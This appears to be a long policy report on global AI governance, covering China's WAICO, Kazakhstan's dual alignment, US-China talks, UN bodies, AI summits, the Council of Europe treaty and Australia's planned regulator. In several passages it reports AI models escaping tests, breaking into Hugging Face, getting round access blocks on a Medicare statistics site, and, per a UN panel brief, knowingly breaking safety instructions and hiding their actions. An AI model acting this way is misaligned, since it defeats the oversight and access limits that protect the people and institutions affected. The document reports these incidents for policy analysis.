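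Rules on deployment also have a gap, because they don't cover what a model does during testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was using them in that form. A country could have regulated every hospital, bank and ministry that used AI and still had no rule that applied. The stronger cyber defences that Leicht recommends might have limited the harm, but preventing the escape was up to OpenAI.

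## China's new organisation, its open models and its talks with Washington

American export orders, the White House accord and the EU's AI Act affect countries that had no vote on them. China has offered these countries an organisation in which every member votes. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he warned of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials called the planned body a "useful supplement" to the United Nations.

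The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is also the best evidence so far of what Chinese leadership on AI rules would look like. Fear of that leadership is the most influential argument in Washington for American leadership.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in the audience, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

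SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists WAICO's first 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa are among the larger members.

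The United States stayed out, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, and the European Union and all its member states. India's absence is more surprising, because it belongs with China to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, through which Beijing also promotes cooperation on AI. The United Arab Emirates, another BRICS member, is absent too. India and the Emirates have both joined Pax Silica. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only Brazil, Kenya and South Africa are on the list.

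SESEC cites an estimate by a centre linked to the Chinese government that the organisation's 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. This overstates the population share, which recent estimates put at about 40 per cent, or 3.3 billion people. More than two in five of those people live in China. China is also the only member that makes leading models, so the other members are its customers.

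### One member, one vote

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the founding agreement article by article. Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership, but the members must approve each application. The members meet once a year in a Council, which makes the decisions that a Secretariat carries out. At least two-thirds must attend. They try to reach consensus, but if they can't, a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

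If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 would have to attend a meeting, and 18 of them could pass a proposal. Magliveras's numbers for the original 29 are slightly too low because he rounds down. With only three members, the minimum for the agreement to take effect, two could meet, but both would have to agree, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. Magliveras wrongly fears that one could decide alone.

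China has one vote and no veto in its new organisation. On paper, this is more equal than the UN Security Council, and far more equal than Pax Silica, where the State Department calls the meetings and members do not vote.

The value of a vote depends on what the Council can decide. The agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI. The organisation's functions are to match suppliers with customers, train people, share research, encourage open-source development and align members' strategies, rules and technical standards. These functions do not include the power to test a model, inspect a laboratory or fine a developer.

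Technical standards could still matter a lot. For example, the Council might recommend a common format for hospital AI systems that Chinese suppliers already use. A hospital in Zambia that chose to follow the recommendation would then find it easier to buy from China. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and considers it an open question whether members will shape the standards or adopt Chinese ones. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty, and that UN bodies would then find its work hard to ignore.

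Members have equal votes, but money could also give some of them more influence than others. They will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which puts countries into classes and has a separate class for the poorest. The organisation can also earn revenue from projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's aims. Even so, if Chinese companies pay for most of the training courses, delegates from poor countries may hesitate to vote against Beijing.

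None of this has been tested in practice. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that work to set up the organisation was continuing. At that point the agreement still needed two more ratifications to take effect.

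### Beijing's promise of inclusion

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the same conference, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese institutes contrast an open, multilateral path through WAICO with an American path of export controls, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

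Part of the promise is genuine. Membership is open, members have equal votes, and as far as is publicly known Beijing hasn't asked any member to leave an American group. Countries that are rarely invited to write technical standards will be able to take part in discussions about them.

The practical help is modest so far. Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten a year for each of the roughly 130 developing countries.

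The larger gap concerns Chinese developers. Beijing decides which models they must submit for review and which may leave the country, and WAICO gives other members no part in those decisions. An Ethiopian official worried about what a Moonshot AI model can do has no more say in Beijing than in California. Most leading Chinese laboratories had published no safety evaluations as of 2025, and joining WAICO gives nobody the right to demand one.

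China holds that each state should develop AI according to its own circumstances, a principle that goes back to a governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023. This emphasis on national sovereignty appeals to governments that don't want to be lectured about surveillance or censorship. It also protects China from foreign demands about how its companies train their models. But a body founded on non-interference is badly placed to govern frontier AI, because the dangerous decisions are made inside one member's borders.

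### Open weights and the October draft

China's open-weight models make its promise of inclusion more believable than the treaty alone could. A ministry in Jakarta can adapt one to Indonesian and keep using it whatever officials in Beijing or Washington decide. An official quoted by China Daily said China had promoted an open ecosystem and "firmly rejected closed and exclusive development models". The American order of June made this argument easy to put to other governments.

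The companies that publish the weights have their own commercial reasons, since free models win users whom Chinese firms might struggle to reach with a paid service. The Chinese state therefore spends very little for the diplomatic benefit, but open weights also give Beijing less control than a closed service would. The American company Meta has published open weights too, and Kazakhstan's two best-known Kazakh-language models both use them.

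On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

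The draft would affect later models, but people who already have Qwen or Kimi K3 would keep them. Officials who can grant a licence can usually refuse it, even if it is a simplified one.

The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but leave foreigners free to use them through websites, apps and APIs. A bank in Jakarta could therefore send its requests to a listed model in China, but would need Beijing's permission before a supplier installed the same model in the bank's own data centre. The June order closed remote access to foreigners, whereas the Chinese draft would leave it open and restrict local installation, which protects a customer from being watched or cut off.

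There is a reasonable safety case for this, because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published. People who want Washington to test and block dangerous models can hardly object when Beijing gives itself a similar power. But the members of WAICO, the customers whom the promise of openness was meant to attract, had no vote on which 23 technologies went on the list.

### Kazakhstan joins both

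Kazakhstan, a country of about 21 million people between Russia and China, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed both. In October, Assel Bitabar wrote in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, that Kazakhstan was still the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO.

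Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become another export industry. It mostly needs American hardware to do this. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. In June it signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia, for a "Data Center Valley" in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. Madiyev says the site will cost $10 billion and have 100,000 Nvidia chips. That is twice as many chips as the basic quota under the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have allowed, and the rule measured quotas in H100s, which are much slower than the new chips. Google Cloud has also agreed to operate from Astana, the capital.

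These are mostly plans. Madiyev expects 186 megawatts of capacity to open in 2027, and each large shipment of chips may need Washington's approval.

Kazakhstan's gains from China are harder to quantify. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026) cites local officials who say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion there in 2025, but that figure covers every industry and predates WAICO. RUSI notes that China supplies parts of several layers of the country's AI system. The clearest gain from joining WAICO was status. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the Shanghai conference and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and Guterres. He told the audience that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

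Kazakhstan looked to the United States for chips, and to China for a founding member's vote and a prominent role in its new organisation. A government could reasonably turn to both countries, because neither offered all of these things.

Washington objected within weeks. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI opportunity. According to *Быть частью всего* (2026), an account of the Reuters report by the Central Asian news site StanRadar, Kazakhstan might have to choose between the American and Chinese groups. By October the department was saying publicly that a country taking part "substantively" in projects with a rival vision of AI could not count as a trusted member of Pax Silica, Fortune reports. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that AI "should not be owned by major countries".

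The American worry has a sound basis. Kazakhstan has long borders with both China and Russia, smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China, and a site with 100,000 more would be an obvious target. But inspections and limits on who may rent the machines would address that risk directly. Leaving WAICO would not make the chips safer, so the warning was about loyalty at least as much as security.

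The State Department also added this condition after Kazakhstan had joined. The Pax Silica declaration does not forbid membership of other groups, and the other signatories had no vote on the new requirement. The word "substantively" may allow a country to remain a member of the Shanghai organisation if it does very little there.

Kazakhstan has not chosen a side. On 2 October, after the warning became known, two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre. Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece published in the Astana Times on 9 November, still described the country as having partnerships with both sides. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now at Harvard, told Fortune that her country was in a "very precarious spot".

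Kazakhstan does have bargaining power, because it has minerals that chipmakers need and cheap electricity for data centres, which have become politically difficult to build in the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places "swing countries" and thinks the rivalry gives them power. But that power is uneven, because American companies can find electricity elsewhere, while a half-built data centre is of little use without an export licence for its chips. Washington's decisions on the Ekibastuz chips will be a much better test of how serious its warning is than the letter was.

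### What the two governments said and what they wrote down

While recruiting partners, the two governments also talked to each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares the two sides' differing accounts of that meeting. The claim that the leaders agreed on human control of military decisions comes from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no written statement from the talks that included this claim.

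| Subject | Who reported it | What is on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue and an incident channel (September) | The US government | An American announcement |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | President Trump | No details |
| AI "always under human control" (November) | The Chinese government | The phrase, in China's account of the talks |
| Humans involved in all military decisions made with AI (November) | Scott Bessent | Nothing in the statements released afterwards |

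The incident channel could be the most useful of these. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and a call from Washington might prevent a dangerous mistake. Whether Washington calls depends on practical details, such as which incidents count and whether a developer has to tell its own government in time.

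Bessent's claim about military decisions would be the most important if it held, but it has the least support in writing. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi made a narrower but firmer promise. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who spends ten minutes approving a model's list of 500 targets is involved in the decision, but few people would say that he made it.

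Spoken agreements let officials test an idea before lawyers argue over the wording, and they give negotiators something to build on. But generals in either country can't train their staff to follow an agreement that their own government hasn't published.

### If the two producers agreed

If the talks led the United States and China to sign a detailed agreement on frontier models, the agreement would cover most of the companies that could build a dangerous model and most of the world's AI computing power.

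Small groups of countries can also reach agreements quickly. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of wider talks had stalled. More than a hundred countries later joined. People in Japan and Polynesia took no part in the negotiations, but they got less radioactive fallout, and it is hard to argue that they should have waited for a conference of all nations. An agreement that stopped the United States and China from releasing a model able to design a pathogen would similarly help people in other countries.

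France and China refused to join the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. A two-party agreement on AI would have the same weakness if Mistral or a company in the Gulf reached the frontier a few years later. It would need other countries' help with enforcement even sooner, because Chinese companies train models in South-East Asian data centres, and the machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands and Japan.

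A harder problem is what the two governments would choose to agree on. Both fear losing control of a model or stumbling into a war, and other countries' interests largely overlap with theirs on those subjects, but not on access to models. Washington and Beijing could agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability, while each kept the right to decide who could use its closed models. Such a deal would have a serious safety argument behind it, but it would also take away the fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend to everybody else. A Brazilian hospital would be somewhat safer from terrorists but much more exposed to the next order like the one in June, and Brazil would have had no chance to ask for a guarantee of supply in return.

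Neither government has proposed this, but China's draft controls and the American order each contain part of it. WAICO might not protect its members either. As far as is publicly known, no member except China took part in the Shenzhen talks, although China had told the others that AI should not belong to the major countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a middle course. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the hardest points first, and other countries improved the terms before they were asked to sign. In August 1967 their delegations presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons then pressed for changes, and before the treaty opened for signature in 1968 they had won a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept that promise poorly, and India never joined, partly because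 it thought the bargain unfair.

Other states could try the same with AI, because the producers would need their help to check that both sides were complying. Malaysia, for example, belongs to WAICO and hosts data centres that American and Chinese companies use. It could ask for guaranteed access to closed models in return for letting inspectors in.

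## The United Nations, the AI summits and the Council of Europe treaty

Malaysia can already put such a request to other governments at the United Nations, but nobody there can make the United States or China agree to it. The UN now has two bodies for AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss what to do. Outside the UN, governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the first international treaty to set legal duties on AI.

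### How the UN chose forty experts

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution for both bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution calls for one report a year from the panel on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may warn that safeguards are failing but may not tell a government which law to pass.

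According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 places. Members serve for three years and speak for themselves, not for their governments. No country or employer may have more than two members. China, Germany and the United States each have two, and eight members come from Africa.

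In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members cast no vote. Ukraine supported the panel itself but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions.

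Governments had already argued about who might influence the experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing it. Yet four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. The UN lists only two members as American, so at least two of these four are listed under other countries. A limit on members per nationality therefore does little to reduce the influence of one country's companies, though a panel without anyone from the industry would know less about the models.

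The panel works much faster than its best-known predecessor, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports take six or seven years. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which slows the process but makes the findings harder for them to disown. The AI panel publishes its reports without government approval, so a government that dislikes one can more easily ignore it.

### What the panel has reported

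The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in its preliminary July report. A government that waits for good evidence about a danger may act too late, while one that acts now may act on poor evidence. Government experts mostly see only the test results that developers choose to share. The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use, but little research on whether they work.

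The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies. The report comes close once, when it describes the existing summits and forums as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and calls a permanent UN platform a promising option. That may be right, but the panel is a UN body and so is hardly neutral on the question.

On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the panel, the most immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cyber security. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide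 what they are doing.

Two months is quick for a body with members from 37 countries, and counts against the claim that universal institutions are always too slow. But the panel was only describing an incident, which is much easier than agreeing on a rule. It also cannot demand OpenAI's records. The brief is probably most useful to a ministry in a country like Ghana, which has no evaluators of its own.

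### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies and campaigners. All 193 members could attend, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists delegations from 163 countries. It puts attendance at about 3,000 people, including more than 60 ministers.

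In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments put building capacity first, meaning the computers, skills and institutions that a country needs to use and govern AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. Giving governments a wider say might therefore not produce stricter rules for frontier models, because many governments may care more about getting AI than about restraining the companies that make it.

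The meeting produced a summary, which its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development but carries wide-ranging risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can benefit from AI and govern it.
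- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- "No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone."

Hardly any delegation would object to these points, which don't require governments to do anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that this problem persists because the wide membership that makes the UN's process legitimate also makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

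Countries may find some technical work easier to agree on. At Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that they agree by 2027 on a minimum set of shared terms and methods, including a common way to report AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). If an escaped model damaged a hospital network in Peru, a common format would let Peruvian officials compare the damage with a report the developer had filed in Brussels or California, provided someone sent it to them.

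Neither UN body can test a model, inspect a company, fine anyone or order a government to restore access. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and both must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Dialogue's second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are supposed to negotiate "common understandings" on priorities, and the General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the two bodies.

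Both bodies must also leave out military AI. Separate talks on that subject are going badly. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of less formal summits on responsible military AI, but only 35 of the 85 states at the 2026 meeting signed its declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. More than 60 had endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024.

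### Four summits, from safety to adoption

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits, and each host changed the name and emphasis.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, "AI Safety Summit", November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | To cooperate with some governments on testing models before and after release |
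| Seoul, "AI Seoul Summit", May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | To publish safety frameworks, and to hold back models whose risks they cannot reduce enough |
| Paris, "AI Action Summit", February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | No new joint safety promise |
| New Delhi, "AI Impact Summit", February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | To share anonymised findings on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages |

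The Bletchley declaration warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also commissioned the scientific report that became Bengio's *International AI Safety Report*. The United States and China both signed the declaration, which was a real achievement, but it did not say what either had to do about the danger.

The promises in Seoul went further. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and China's Zhipu, made them at first, and the number later rose to twenty. Each company promised to decide what level of risk it considered intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't. The companies were to publish these frameworks before the Paris summit, and about a dozen had done so by the spring of 2025. Because each company set its own level, it could keep its promise by choosing a lenient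 one.

In Paris, the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain, two of the most active governments at Bletchley, refused to sign the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States refused because it feared too much regulation. Britain did so partly because it thought the text included too little about national security and avoided some of the hard questions.

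The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which was mostly about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary cooperation. As the summits shifted their focus from safety to adoption, more countries signed the declarations, but the declarations contained fewer commitments. American pressure was partly responsible, but India also wanted a summit about what AI could do for farmers, patients and schools, and the submissions to Geneva suggest that many other governments had similar priorities.

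### Why Washington rejects global governance

The Trump administration has spoken against international control of AI several times. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that American officials did so at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to Lokmat Times (2026). He urged other countries to build their own sovereign AI on American technology.

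That month, the American delegate to the General Assembly objected on grounds of national sovereignty and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Neither body can regulate anything, so this claim is wrong as a description of them. It is more reasonable as a prediction, because the Dialogue's supporters hope it will lead to common rules. A body in which authoritarian governments have equal votes could also produce rules that help them censor or spy on their citizens. Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee shows that political disputes can arise even over a panel of scientists.

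The argument against centralised control is harder to reconcile with the June order, which came four months after Kratsios's speech. A country that had followed his advice and built on American technology would have accepted another kind of central control.

American officials have taken some part in the UN process. The White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation at "the working level". It lets American officials hear the discussion without giving it much authority.

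### A treaty that lets governments choose how to treat companies

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure public bodies' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, keep records that allow people to challenge important decisions, and provide a way to complain. For example, if a benefits office used AI to refuse someone's claim, the claimant should be able to find out that AI was used and contest the result. Governments must also consider whether to ban some uses.

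These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the duties directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States pressed for this flexibility during the negotiations, while the EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies fully. A government could arguably satisfy the weaker option with voluntary promises like those in the White House accord, so a town council that uses a chatbot may face stricter requirements under the treaty than the company that built it.

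The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research, but it does cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That might well include a test in which a model broke into a hospital's records. The convention therefore addresses the recent escapes more directly than the EU's AI Act does.

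The United States (under President Biden), the EU and Britain signed the convention on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Signing does not make the duties binding. The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By late 2025 no signatory had ratified it, so it was not in force. Once it is in force, the members will report to one another, and the convention will have no court or fines of its own.

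The Council's 46 members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Japan, Israel and Australia. No government from Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia or the Caribbean took part, and neither did China. A country that stayed out of the negotiations can join only after the treaty is in force and all the existing parties agree to invite it. If Kenya joined this way, it would get a vote among the parties on a text it did not help write.

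### Attendance and influence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Okolo and Raji likewise complain that the OECD's AI principles gained support without most of these countries. The Geneva meeting let them speak, which is only a first step towards influence.

To change a technical rule, a delegation needs people who can understand a safety test, propose better wording and return for the next meeting. Okolo and Raji trace the shortage of such people to schools and universities. In low- and middle-income countries, an estimated 70 per cent of children cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten. Universities there often lack computing power and specialist teachers, and many of the best researchers leave for richer countries. According to the Global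 Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants at a side event in Geneva spoke of moving from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" and named money as the largest and least discussed part of the problem.

The co-chairs' summary from Geneva would probably have been different if developing countries had not taken part, since two of its four points mention the capacity that their governments wanted. Their influence on the text has brought them less in practice, because the summary does not commit anyone to pay for computers or train engineers.

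J.P. Singh, who studies AI policy at George Mason University, thinks influence is already more widely spread than accounts of an American-Chinese race suggest. He, Manpriya Dua and Amarda Shehu examined the AI strategies of more than 70 countries and several international organisations for a 2026 article in *International Affairs*. They used topic modelling, in which a computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. One group might contain "ethics", "rights" and "trust", and another "start-up", "investment" and "export". Countries whose strategies mix these groups in similar proportions form a cluster.

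Singh summarises the results in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026). EU countries cluster around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain belongs to both groups. The World Bank's approach has much in common with those of many developing countries. The United States and China fall into no cluster because each has its own strategy, focused on global dominance and research.

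This is good evidence that most governments have not copied American or Chinese strategies. It is weaker evidence that they influence one another, because two ministries may use the same words when they face similar problems or hire the same consultants. Singh's example of India Stack, a digital system for identity and payments, is more convincing because other developing countries are imitating a system that already works. But a strategy records what a government hopes to do. Chile's strategy could closely resemble Spain's while Chilean hospitals used an American model that neither government could inspect.

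### Shared evidence before binding rules

None of these bodies could have reversed the June order. The safety promises made at the summits were voluntary, the Council of Europe's treaty covered other matters, and the Dialogue did not meet until the models were back.

Supporters reply that governments seldom accept binding rules before they agree on the problem, and that rules work better when many countries regard them as fair. The Seoul promises give this argument some support. Within about sixteen months, the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both called for published or documented safety frameworks much like those companies had promised at the summit. Officials in Brussels and Sacramento might have had the same idea anyway, but the companies could hardly call such frameworks unworkable after promising them. The frameworks became enforceable only because California and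 the EU had a territory or market in which to enforce them.

Climate change is a reason not to expect too much from shared evidence. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. The reply is therefore persuasive that shared evidence has to come before binding rules, but it does not show that the rules will follow.

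Supporters of international rules have a better precedent in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemical. Two and a half years later, in Montreal, they agreed to cut CFCs by half within about a decade, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Every UN member has joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

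The negotiators in Montreal reached agreement before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, so they made the treaty easy to revise. Expert panels review the science regularly. If the members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can tighten the limits on a listed chemical for all members, without each country having to ratify the change. A treaty on frontier models could use the same method to update its tests.

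Countries joined the Montreal Protocol because of its incentives as well as its fairness. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 paid for much of those countries' switch to other chemicals. The UN's AI bodies cannot offer comparable rewards or penalties, but states that supply chips or have large markets could.

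The politics of limiting CFCs were also much easier. The United States, home to the largest CFC producer, DuPont, pushed for strict limits. DuPont came to support international controls in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. Today the US government opposes global rules on AI, and no developer has a harmless substitute that would do the same work as a frontier model.

CFCs were also easier to define and detect than dangerous AI models. A chemist can identify a CFC from a sample, whereas a model's danger depends partly on its safeguards, the tools it can use and the person using it. In 2018 scientists realised from air measurements that somebody was producing a banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, though its chips and electricity use might reveal it.

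## Australia's choices

Australia has no frontier AI developer. It takes part in international talks on AI safety and belongs to Pax Silica. In December 2025 its government decided against a general AI law. Eleven months later it proposed a regulator that could punish American developers, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government website.

### From existing laws to a regulator

In 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped them. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reports that ministers said established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended against guardrails because it feared they would discourage innovation. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025),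 in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision a "major reversal". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign-policy institute, called it a "structural gamble" because some risks involve privacy, employment and national security at once.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, changed course on 15 July 2026. He announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, which the government hoped to put before parliament early in 2027, and an Office of AI in his department. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) told businesses to expect enforceable duties specific to AI. Most of the detail in Albanese's announcement concerned data centres and copyright, and he said little about dangerous models.

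Australia's duties on model safety came after a break-in by an OpenAI model. On 18 June, while researching public spending on medicines, the model got round the blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files but no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email address that officials check once a day, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious breach.

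On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place while they develop a model and after they release it
- identify and reduce major risks
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
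- let independent testers assess their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

Ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider changing the criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model does harm that the developer did not take reasonable steps to stop. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Presumably nobody at OpenAI meant to break into Medicare, and the proposed offence would not require prosecutors to prove that anybody did.

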